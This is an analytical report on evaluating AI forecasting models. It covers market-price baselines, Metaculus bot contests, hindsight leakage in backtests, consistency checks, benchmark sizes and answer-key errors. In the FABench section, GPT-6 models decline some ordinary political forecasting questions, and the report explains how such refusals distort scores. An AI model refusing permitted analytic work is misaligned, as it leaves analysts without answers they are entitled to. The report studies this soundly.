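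Another concern is that with enough evaluations, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance, as a survey respondent remarks in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. If 40 systems each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a lucky pass, at least one would pass 87 per cent of the time. Their results are less independent than that because many answer the same questions, but the preliminary leaderboard shows that the concern is real. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, and three of the four had fallen below them by mid-April. Seventeen entries from several developers are harder to attribute to luck, though a run of favourable questions could help them all at once.

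### The market price as a baseline

GPT-4.5 led the models in October 2025 partly by copying market forecasts. Its prompts for market questions included the market's probability, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those probabilities. On 26 of 122 questions, it gave exactly the market's number. Bastani and colleagues reported this themselves, noting that copying works because markets are accurate, but that it reveals little about what a model can do.

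A fair test of forecasters who have seen the market price is whether they improve on it. Dominus ran this test on 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions each. By 11 August 2026, 442 of them had done significantly worse than the market. None had done significantly better, after a correction for the lucky results expected from 527 tests.

The prompts contained a price from ten days before the deadline, while the score that Dominus tested uses the price on the deadline itself, so Dominus's description of this as losing to the price the forecasters "were handed" isn't quite right. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. A model that copied the price in its prompt would therefore do slightly worse than the deadline price, and with enough questions it would be counted as losing to it. According to the same analysis, submitting the prompt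 price unchanged would earn an index of about 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries, or 75 per cent, scored no higher. This count makes no allowance for luck, but it supports the same general conclusion.

The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market. Each did better than the deadline price by a margin that would be significant if it were the only test (p = 0.017 and p = 0.004). Dominus argues that these two results can fairly be read without the correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks earlier. This argument is persuasive for the superforecasters, since the institute chose them as its baseline before they made any forecasts. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had already done well on the same leaderboard.

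*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, reaches a harsher conclusion. It finds that across 25 rounds the leading models add close to no information to a market price, and that the amount has not grown with model size, while superforecasters easily pass the same test. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its figures for people come from one round.

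The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's account, the system only matched the market, and its written reasoning described relying heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters gave a September 2025 cut a probability of 100 per cent, while the AI's forecast fluctuated below 90 per cent. The superforecasters were right, but one decision is little evidence of skill.

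An intelligence analyst usually has no market price to copy. Nobody trades contracts on a secret missile stockpile, and the agencies closed their own prediction market in 2020. A comparison that the leaderboard does not display is more relevant to her. The institute runs its own simple versions of the models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus finds that their median index is 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Always answering 50 per cent would earn 50. These versions have no search tools, and a system like Cassi's would surely do better. But an agency that chose a model for its rank on market questions could be selecting mainly for the ability to use a market price that the agency won't have.

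### Metaculus's professionals and bots

Metaculus, one of the sites that supply market questions, runs a contest that avoids several of these objections. Each season it pays professional forecasters to answer new questions and gives the same questions to AI systems, or bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers January to April 2026, when ten professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half, without seeing what the professionals had said.

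Metaculus chose its bot team on one set of questions and compared it with the professionals on 99 others. With 173 bots, the ten with the best scores would have included some lucky ones, but a bot that qualified by luck would have to be lucky again to do well on the second set. ForecastBench could answer the objection about repeated entries in the same way.

The contest scores the bots against the professionals. If an event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability they gave it and p is the professionals' probability. If the bots said 60 per cent and the professionals 70, the score is −15.4. The last column below converts each season's average score into the typical ratio between the two probabilities.

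| Season | Bots' average score | Significant lead for professionals | Bots' probability for the outcome, relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 89.3% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | 91.5% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 83.8% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 81.8% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 99.7% |

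The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The professionals were ahead in every season, but by 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from chance. In spring the 95 per cent interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a small lead. Good Judgment's remark in July that the professionals had led every contest "by a large margin" was true only of the earlier seasons.

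Individually, nine of the ten professionals would have beaten every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The bots are strongest in small groups. In summer, a team of the ten best scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

This is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's, because the human forecasts are current and the humans and AIs answered the same questions. However, it covers only events a few months ahead, and 99 questions are enough to detect only a fairly large gap. Metaculus also runs an open contest, the Metaculus Cup. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results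 because open contests are less strict than a direct match.

### What waiting does to a score

ForecastBench keeps a new entry off its main leaderboard for 50 days because rankings based on less time are too unstable. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and could not appear until 20 October. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, found in 2026 that a model stays at the top of its index for a median of about seven weeks, so a leading model has often been replaced by the time ForecastBench can publish a reliable score for it.

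Some questions take years to resolve. Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasting research concentrates on the short term because scientists don't want to wait fifty years for their results. A good record at 30 days is little evidence of accuracy on forecasts for 2036, which may matter more to a policymaker.

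Scoring only the questions that have resolved so far can also give a false result. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve to yes at any time before then, but to no only at the deadline. Suppose a tester asks of 100 governments, "Will this government fall within a year?", and 20 of them fall, five in each quarter. Model C gives every government a 20 per cent chance of falling, and model D gives every government a 90 per cent chance.

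| | Questions resolved | Model C's Brier score | Model D's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three months | 5, all yes | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| After a year | 20 yes, 80 no | 0.16 | 0.65 |

After three months the alarmist model looks almost perfect, but at the end of the year it scores much worse than the other model. A tester can prevent this by waiting until a question's deadline has passed before counting any answer, even one that is known early. ForecastBench's dataset questions avoid the problem because they have fixed dates. For market questions, the provisional scores in its original design reduced the problem, because the 95 governments still standing would also have counted, each scored against the probability the crowd gave it at the time. The drawback is that the crowd's opinion serves as the answer key for most of the year.

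A conditional forecast, like many in the Canadian intelligence reports, cannot be scored if its condition is not met. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tried conditional questions on models about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers are now testing with Freeciv, a computer strategy game where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. This gives them answers to conditional questions, but only about the game.

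### Checking forecasts before the events

A tester who can't wait for events to happen can ask a model several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Paleka and colleagues (2025) scored forecasting models this way, using rules of probability that hold whatever happens. The chances that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 100 per cent. Two events together can't be more likely than either alone. An event can't be more likely by June than by December of the same year.

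Suppose a model gives a 30 per cent chance that a country will test a missile by 30 June and a 22 per cent chance that it will do so by 31 December. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any test by 30 June is also a test by 31 December. If the model had given 26 per cent for both, its total Brier score would have been better whatever happened.

| What happens | Total score for 30% and 22% | Total score for 26% and 26% |
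|---|---|---|
| Test by 30 June | 1.098 | 1.095 |
| Test between July and December | 0.698 | 0.615 |
| No test | 0.138 | 0.135 |

The tester therefore knows on the day of the forecast that the model could have done better, without knowing whether the country will test anything. The size of the violation also roughly measures how far off at least one of the two numbers must be.

Some questions in ForecastBench's early rounds could be used for checks of this kind. Half of the 1,000 questions were pairs of events, and models had to give a probability for each of the four combinations (both happen, only the first, only the second, neither). These four numbers should add up to 100 per cent, and the chances of "both" and "only the first" should add up to the model's separate forecast for the first event. The models did badly on the pairs. With pairs included, the best model scored 0.130 and the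 superforecasters 0.076, even though Karger and colleagues calculated the human figures by treating the events in each pair as independent, which probably understates human skill. The gap could come from probabilities that don't add up correctly or from poor judgement of how events are connected, and a consistency check would show how much came from the faulty sums. Models have improved since, but *Tetlock Among the Machines* notes in August 2026 that AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability.

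Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because consistent answers can still be badly wrong. A model that wrongly treated the country's missile programme as abandoned might answer 1 per cent for June and 2 per cent for December. These answers are consistent, but if the country tests a missile in May, they score 0.98 and 0.96, close to the worst possible. A developer could also train a model to give consistent answers, or use a program to adjust them afterwards, without adding any information about missiles.

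The method needs no answer key, so an analyst can use it on questions that will never resolve and on secret material inside her own network. She might ask a model how likely it is that a country has more than 100 missiles in storage and then, in a separate conversation, more than 150. If the model answers 60 and 75 per cent, she shouldn't rely on those answers, because any country with more than 150 missiles also has more than 100. If it answers 75 and 60 per cent, it passes, but the same answers would pass even if the country had no missiles in storage.

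## Replaying past events to avoid the wait

Live scoring takes weeks or years, and a consistency check is quick but can't show whether a forecast is right. Backtesting avoids the wait by scoring forecasts against outcomes the tester already knows. The tester picks a past date and asks a model to forecast later events using only what was public by then. In October 2026, for example, a tester could ask a model to forecast, as of 1 July, whether British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6 per cent first reported for the first quarter. The official figure came out on 13 August, so the tester can score the answer immediately.

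The score is only meaningful if nothing from after 1 July reaches the model, and such leakage is hard to prevent.

### How later information gets in

A model's training data may include the outcome. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for each model to warn users about stale answers, but the date doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Its first response was that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of the meeting, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a good guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. It is safest to ask only about events after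 the model's release.

Search tools are another source of leaks. Most search engines can limit results to a date range, but a page may keep its original date after its publisher rewrites it. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

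Search results can reveal later events even when the old pages themselves haven't changed, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a tester who uses only questions with known answers asks a model in 2025 a question written in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the date of the test can work out that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10 per cent in another, needed little or no forecasting for reasons like this. Their remedy is to use a question only if every possible answer would have been settled by the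 time of the test.

Questions written from old news reports have a similar fault. One asks whether somebody will find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask that before it happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of the questions in the dataset it comes from are too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective. They also say they have no proof that such flaws inflated any published score.

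### Recording searches while questions are open

In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how much leaky searches can inflate a score. They took 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Every two days from 14 September 2026, their program sent queries about each question to four commercial search services and stored the results. They call the results for one question at one collection time an evidence state. They collected 614 evidence states, containing about 131,000 search results, and the search requests cost about $130.

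After the events, the researchers could give a model the stored results in order, as if it were following the news. The results date from before the outcome, so they can't contain later information. The program also hides any item that shows the question's market price, because a model could copy it.

To see what would have happened without the recording, the researchers reran searches for 60 settled questions, asking each service to return only earlier pages. A language model that knew the outcomes then judged whether the search results revealed them. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made forecasts from the same results.

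| Search results | Questions whose outcome they all but stated | Brier score of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, stored while open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, rerun with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, rerun with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, rerun with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

Exa's filter made almost no difference, since the figure without it was 90 per cent. It removes pages with a late date but lets through undated pages, which made up 61 per cent of the results. The 10 per cent for the stored searches comes mostly from false alarms by the judge and facts that were already public, so the other percentages are probably somewhat high too. The effect on the scores is still very large. A tester who trusted Exa's filter would have reported a score of 0.080, far better than the 0.176 for market prices on the full set of questions.

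Given the stored evidence, four models scored between 0.217 and 0.244 on their last forecast before each event. Without any evidence, they scored between 0.258 and 0.300, which is worse than always answering 50 per cent.

The choice of search service mattered more than the choice of model. Gemini scored 0.212 with results from the fourth service, Parallel, and 0.255 with results from Serper. That is a difference of 0.043, compared with 0.027 between the best and worst of the four models. Most of the difference comes from Serper, by far the cheapest service, and the other three are within 0.006 of each other. If two agents each use their own search tool, a tester could easily mistake a better search service for better judgment. An agency would also have to repeat the test with its internal search system, because a score obtained with Tavily may not hold there.

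Tao and colleagues also used the recordings to test ways of keeping notes. A model that carried short notes from one evidence state to the next scored about as well as one that reread everything, and it processed half as much text. But the notes could preserve a mistake. Before the Norwegian central bank raised interest rates in September, all four models kept noting that inflation was softening and lowered their forecasts of a rise, while the market price went up.

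Even with a recording, ranking a new model requires a wait, because the researchers rank a model only on questions opened after its release. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, after the questions had settled, so they tested it but did not rank it. To rank it, the researchers would need to record a new batch of questions and wait for the events.

### Rebuilding a date that has already passed

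*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents FABench, a test that needs no recording in advance. Its 287 questions, on subjects from finance to weather, all require a forecast as of 1 July 2026. Each model does its own research, with up to 100 searches and page reads per question.

Part of the evidence comes from an archive of about 20.1 million English news pages, saved by the web archive Common Crawl before 1 July, and the last versions of 684 Wikipedia articles from before that date. Publishers cannot rewrite these copies. The archive's search tool ranks pages using only words in the archive, so later events cannot raise a page's rank.

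The archive lacks many company and government pages, so the models can also search the live web. Before a model sees a live page, the page goes through these steps:

1. A program asks Google for pages from before 1 July, rejects prediction-market sites and downloads the current text of the rest.
2. A second language model, the reviewer, removes menus, adverts and lists of newer headlines. It sees the page and the cutoff date but not the question or its answer, so it can't favour pages that point to the right outcome.
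3. The reviewer decides whether the remaining text could have been public before 1 July. A June forecast about August passes, but a report of what happened in August fails. If the timing is unclear, the reviewer can run two searches and read three other pages.
4. The program withholds the whole page if it reveals later events or if the reviewer is still unsure.

In the runs that used only the live web, the reviewer withheld 16 per cent of 302,561 pages, counting a page each time a search returned it. To check for errors, Wang and colleagues had the reviewer judge 3,087 pages twice, once with little reasoning and once with much more. The two verdicts agreed on 95.7 per cent of pages. With little reasoning, the reviewer passed 14 pages, or 0.5 per cent, that it judged to reveal later information when it reasoned more.

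This check measures consistency more than accuracy. The same model gave both verdicts, so the count leaves out any clue it missed both times, and the researchers don't report having people check the results. Small error rates also add up. If each page independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a leak, a model that sees 100 pages has a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one, although most leaked facts would have nothing to do with its question.

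The archive provides a better check because it can't leak. If the live web had leaked much, models using it should have done far better than models using the archive, but they scored only 0.9 points higher on average on the Brier Index, the 100-point scale that ForecastBench uses. Some of that lead must come from legitimate pages that the archive lacks. In ForecastGym, by comparison, replacing stored results with Exa's filtered ones would have raised Gemini's index by about 19 points. The screening therefore seems to have worked well enough for average scores.

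FABench is weaker at keeping hindsight out of the questions. Programs with access to the outcomes wrote some of them. The selection also breaks the rule that Paleka and colleagues recommend, because every question had been settled by 17 September, although some had deadlines as late as the end of December. One Polymarket question was whether GPT-6 would come out by 30 September. It could be included only if the answer was "yes", because a "no" could not be settled until the deadline had passed. This selection favours models that lean towards "yes", which was the right answer to 62 per cent of the questions.

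Using a single date creates another problem, because many answers may depend on the same cause. Suppose 100 questions all resolve "yes" if one party wins an election and "no" if it loses, and each party has an even chance. A forecaster who honestly answers 50 per cent to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who answers 100 per cent to every question gets either 0, the best possible score, or 1, the worst. If ten gamblers each choose at random between answering 100 per cent to everything and 0 per cent to everything, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score and rank above the honest forecaster. Half of FABench's questions concern finance or the economy, so a surprise in inflation could have helped or hurt a model on many of them at once.

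Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several dates. Wang and colleagues had already used 1 March 2026 as a test date, with an earlier version of their system. Searching the archive raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's index by 3.5 points on the July questions but lowered it by 1.5 points on 232 questions written for March. The comparison isn't exact because the models had fewer searches for the March questions, but it suggests the benefit of searching may depend on the date.

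### The quarter of questions with poor forecasts

On the July questions, search improved the overall index of all eight models that used it. With both sources, the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.4, equivalent to a Brier score of 0.173. Wang and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether the models' average Brier score was better or worse than 0.25, the score for a constant forecast of 50 per cent.

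| | No worse than 0.25 with search | Worse than 0.25 with search |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than 0.25 without search | 159 | 11 |
| Worse than 0.25 without search | 41 | 76 |

The models did badly on 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, whether or not they could search. The researchers picked out these questions using the outcomes, so the group does not identify a type of question on which models fail. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives every event a 74 per cent chance will score worse than 0.25 on the 26 per cent that don't happen, yet will get a good overall score of 0.19.

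Some of the failures still have clear causes. The models gave a 72 to 99 per cent chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast, so the industry consensus the models had found by searching was wrong. When they could search only the live web, four of the same eight models gave a 50 to 75 per cent chance that an uncrewed Indian space mission would launch by mid-September, and it did not launch. Two of the four cited a launch window relayed on social media, although the head of the programme had more recently said the launch would be at the end of the year or later.

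Sorting by subject is more useful for a map, because an analyst knows a question's subject before asking it. With both sources available, the average index was 63 for health, 50 for weather and 49 for culture. Searching lowered the average slightly on geopolitics, perhaps because the news before 1 July contained many competing predictions. The geopolitics and weather figures are very uncertain because they come from only 15 and 13 questions, respectively.

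### Questions that models declined

When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol could search only the archive, they declined some FABench questions, mostly political ones. Astra answered 265 of the 287 questions and Sol answered 264. Both answered all 287 when they could also search the web. Wang and colleagues scored each run only on the questions the model answered.

This makes the scores hard to compare. Adding the archive to the web seems to have improved Astra's index slightly, from 58.33 to 58.42. But on the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting, the index was worse with both sources (58.40) than with the web alone (58.91). Both differences are small enough to be chance.

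Refusals can distort a single row of a map much more. Suppose two equally skilled models face 50 political questions. Each would average a Brier score of 0.08 on the ten easy questions and 0.24 on the 40 hard ones. Model E answers everything, while model F declines the hard ones.

| | Share answered | Score on answered questions | Score if a refusal counts as 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 100% | 0.208 | 0.208 |
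| Model F | 20% | 0.080 | 0.216 |

If the map shows only the score on answered questions, model F looks far better at politics. Counting each refusal as a 50 per cent forecast removes this advantage, but it hides the difference between declining and guessing, and an analyst may prefer a model that declines. The simplest solution is to give both the share of questions answered and the score on those answers, as with the Canadian forecasts that were too vague to mark.

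A refusal also does not show that a model lacks the ability. The developer may have trained it to avoid the subject, and a government might obtain a version without that restriction. Intelligence agencies often ask political questions, so refusals could leave the most important rows of the map almost empty.

### Whether models match the market

Every model in ForecastGym trailed the market. In FABench, six of the eight models that could search scored from 1.8 index points below the market to 2.7 above it, and the best three were slightly ahead of the market. The two comparisons differ in almost every respect.

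| | ForecastGym | FABench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions compared with a market | 144 | 54 |
| Main subjects | Sport and culture | Finance and economy |
| Market price used | At each collection, up to the last before the event | One minute before 1 July |
| Evidence | Fixed results from one search service | The model's own research in an archive and on the web |

The FABench comparison has too few questions to settle much. If the difference between a model's Brier score and the market's has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the margin of error on the average difference is about 0.05 with 54 questions and 0.03 with 144. The best of the four ranked models in ForecastGym trailed by 0.04 in its last forecasts, and FABench could easily miss a gap of that size.

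FABench's markets may also have been easier to match. FABench took 33 of its 54 questions directly from Polymarket, and half of those had less than about $10,400 in total trades. A price set by so little money may not reflect much information. The researchers paired the other 21 questions with Polymarket contracts on the same events, but 19 of those contracts had slightly different rules, so traders weren't forecasting exactly the same thing.

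The evidence a model can read probably affects its performance as well. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took both tests. In ForecastGym, where it could read only the stored results, it trailed the market by 0.044. In FABench, it made an average of 33 searches and page reads per question and had the second-best overall index. Across the eight models, those that read more pages tended to gain more from searching.

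Tao and colleagues reach a similar explanation for the gap in their test. They had Gemini, with access to the outcomes, examine the forecasts that trailed the market most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned sales projections of 46,000 or less, while traders were almost certain of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. The models also sometimes misread the information they had. They all identified that the Panama Canal's limits allowed at most 226 ships in a week, yet three gave a 43 to 60 per cent chance to a total above 225, while the market gave it 6 per cent.

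The two results can therefore both be right. Models that research freely may nearly match thinly traded markets weeks before an event, while models with a fixed set of search results fall behind traders who have better information in the final days. Neither test shows that models reliably beat a market.

### A war in eleven steps

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, apply the method to the kind of crisis an intelligence agency follows. They chose 11 dated points early in the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States, from the announcement of the American operation on 27 February to an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries on 6 March. They based this choice partly on interviews with five people in the region.

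At each point, five models received news articles from 12 outlets, up to a fixed length, and then answered three to five questions. For example, after two missiles flew towards British bases on Cyprus, one question was whether the United Kingdom was likely to become directly involved. Two researchers read every answer and recorded its probability. The models answered 42 scored questions. At every point, they also answered five broader, unscored questions, such as whether the war would become global.

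The score is 1 minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome, so always answering 50 per cent earns 0.50.

| Theme | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Escalation and spread to other countries | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models are more reliable on economic consequences than on political intentions. That is plausible, but the economic questions may have been easier. One was whether gas prices would rise significantly after Qatar stopped production. With only 7 to 13 questions in each group, a few unexpected outcomes could also change the groups' ranking.

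The score rewards forecasters who exaggerate their confidence, as the Brier Index does on a single question. The researchers acknowledge that confident answers can inflate the results, and treat the scores as secondary to the models' written reasoning. They also had to count anything that had not happened by mid-March, when they were writing, as a "no", even though the war was still going on.

The written answers show which evidence each model relied on, which an analyst could use even without a score. On British involvement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited the navy's lack of warships in the Gulf, while Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a higher probability because opposition politicians were calling for Britain to join.

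One of the printed answers also appears to contain a leak. At a point dated 28 February, before Iran's counter-strikes, the models had to say whether Iran would retaliate. Claude wrote that Iran had already struck American bases in five countries and that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father as supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. Li and colleagues do not describe this as a leak, but a likely explanation is that a news outlet updated an article after its original publication date. The models could not have remembered the outcome, because the war began after their training, but the articles they were given could still reveal it.

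### Replaying a classified archive

An intelligence agency could run such a replay on its own files. It would choose a past date, give the model only the cables and reports received by then, and score the model's answers against what the agency learned later. None of these papers discusses classified archives, so this is an inference from their designs.

Suitable questions might already exist. The Canadian study produced 1,514 forecasts with checked outcomes, all written before the events. The analysts' own probabilities could replace the market price as a baseline. At 100 questions per query type, the forecasts would cover about 15 query types. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, the margin of error for each type would be roughly 8 percentage points.

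However, most of those events became public, and current models were probably trained on text about them. Telling a model to disregard the outcome does not work reliably, according to earlier research that Li and colleagues cite. The agency would need events from after the model's release or outcomes that are still secret. If a country hid missiles in a tunnel in 2019 and the agency secretly confirmed it in 2021, a model trained on public text could not have the answer in its training data. The agency could reuse that question on each new model, unlike a question with a public answer, as long as the answer stayed secret and the test stayed on the agency's own network.

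The other kinds of leak would remain. Someone may have corrected a report after the event, or labeled a file once its importance became clear. The agency would need copies saved at the time and a search tool that ranks them without using later information. If it has no such copies, it could start recording now, as Tao and colleagues did, by storing what its internal search returns for each open question.

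Replay also cannot supply an answer that the agency never learned. If the agency estimated in 2019 that a country had 140 missiles and revised that estimate to 180 in 2023, an answer key based on the new estimate will contain any error in it.

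## What expert-checked answers cost and how often they are wrong

An agency with no usable archive can pay experts to write questions and check the answers, as the makers of many well-known tests have done. It needs more questions if it divides its map more finely or wants more precise figures.

### How many questions a map needs

Suppose a model correctly answers 80 per cent of all questions of one type. A tester who asks n of them will get a score close to 80, with a 95 per cent margin of error of

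E = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is 0.8. For a margin of 5 points, n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 questions. A margin of 10 points takes only 62, because doubling the margin cuts the number of questions by three-quarters.

A map with 40 query types at three levels of difficulty has 120 cells. Filling them takes about 29,500 questions for a 5-point margin of error and about 7,400 for a 10-point margin. The table converts these question counts into expert time, counting 1,600 working hours as a year.

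| Expert time per question | 5-point margin | 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 14,760 hours (9 years) | 3,720 hours (2 years) |
| 2 hours | 59,040 hours (37 years) | 14,880 hours (9 years) |
| 8 hours | 236,160 hours (148 years) | 59,520 hours (37 years) |

Half an hour may be enough to check an answer against a document the expert already has open. Two hours is more realistic if one expert writes the question and finds the answer and another checks both.

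A university could spread this work over hundreds of people, but an agency testing a model on secret questions can use only experts with security clearances. Suppose eight people in a government know a country's missile forces well enough to write the questions, and each can spare four hours a week. The three missile cells need 738 questions for a 5-point margin. At two hours per question, the group would need 1,476 hours, or 46 weeks. Outside experts would first need clearances and could then work only in a secure room. The eight insiders also write the agency's assessments, so working on the test would leave them less time for analysis.

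The agency would also have to update some of the questions before testing later models, since last year's correct figure for missile stocks may be wrong this year.

A tester who only wants to locate the capability boundary needs fewer questions in many cells. If the threshold is 90 per cent and a model gets 8 of its first 20 questions right, its true accuracy is probably between 22 and 61 per cent, so the tester can stop testing that cell. Cells close to the threshold need many more questions. For example, estimating an accuracy of 88 per cent to within 2 points takes about 1,000.

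The formula, like the bound on the nuclear classifier's false alarms, assumes that the questions are independent, but test items can be related. For example, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems mainly on software tasks, has a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. If the 246 questions in a cell came in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, they would provide about as much information as 123 independent questions, and the margin would be 7 points instead of 5.

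### What testers have paid

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions, is one of the few large tests with a published budget for questions. It had a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors of accepted questions could also become co-authors of the paper. Nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed.

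The prizes come to $200 for each published question, but that figure excludes most of the labour. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models could not answer. About 13,000 questions passed that test and went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who gave each one to three reviews in the first round. At $200 a question, a map of 29,500 questions would cost about $5.9 million, roughly what the ACE forecasting tournament cost in a year. A government could afford that, but if the questions had to stay secret, it could not offer their writers co-authorship or invite a thousand strangers to contribute.

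The questions would also be the wrong kind for a map, which needs a fair sample of each query type, including easy questions. Phan and colleagues kept only questions that leading models had failed, so their test does not estimate how often a model would be right on the chemistry questions a chemist would actually ask.

The time needed for checking is clearer for GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields, with free use of the web, spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question and got 34 per cent right. At that rate, one check of every question would take more than 224 hours.

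Experts in the right field agreed with the GPQA answer key on 65 per cent of questions, or 74 per cent after discounting those they later identified as flawed. Each remaining disagreement could be an error by the expert or an error in the key. To address this, a smaller set, GPQA Diamond, includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Only 198 questions qualified, so each one required more than twice as much checking as the original total suggests. This rule should remove many bad answers, but it also removes questions on which experts disagree, and an analyst may want a model's help with those.

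FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, takes even longer per question. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. To find out how well people do on it, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered each participant $150 for 4.5 hours, plus a chance at a share of $10,000 in prizes. At the guaranteed pay of about $33 an hour, the 59,040 hours in the middle row of the table would cost about $2 million, though experienced specialists would probably want more.

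A company that pays for a test may also own the answers. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. It has both the problems and the solutions, except for a held-back set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI can publish scores for any model but needs OpenAI's permission to show the problems to anyone else. Rival developers therefore have to trust a test even though a competitor can read most of the answers.

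Some of the most useful tasks have no short answer, so experts have to mark each new model's work. First Proof, a project that asks AI systems for mathematical proofs, paid its graders and brought them to Harvard for two days, according to Scientific American. A tester can cut this expense by having another model mark the work, but that model may add its own mistakes.

METR's work shows that fewer measurements are available as tasks get longer. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, so it needs human completion times as well as a way to mark the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) drew on about 460 attempts by software, machine-learning and security professionals, who earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. METR kept 286 attempts after removing those that failed, broke the rules or were at tasks outside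 the study. Where nobody had succeeded at a task, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of the 31, compared with six in the old suite, and the rest were estimates. This suggests how hard it is to get people to spend a full day or more on a test. Having few long tasks also makes the results at that length imprecise. METR estimated the task length at which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time to be 320 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 170 to 729.

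### Errors in keys that experts had checked

Paying experts does not guarantee a correct answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right and began a human review. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

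The review covered all 350 problems, so the 42 per cent error rate applies to the whole test. The rate was about the same for the ordinary problems (43 per cent) as for the hardest tier (38 per cent). It counts only errors that the reviewers found. A model is good at catching a wrong answer if it can solve the problem itself, so the review could have missed a mistake that the model shared with the author.

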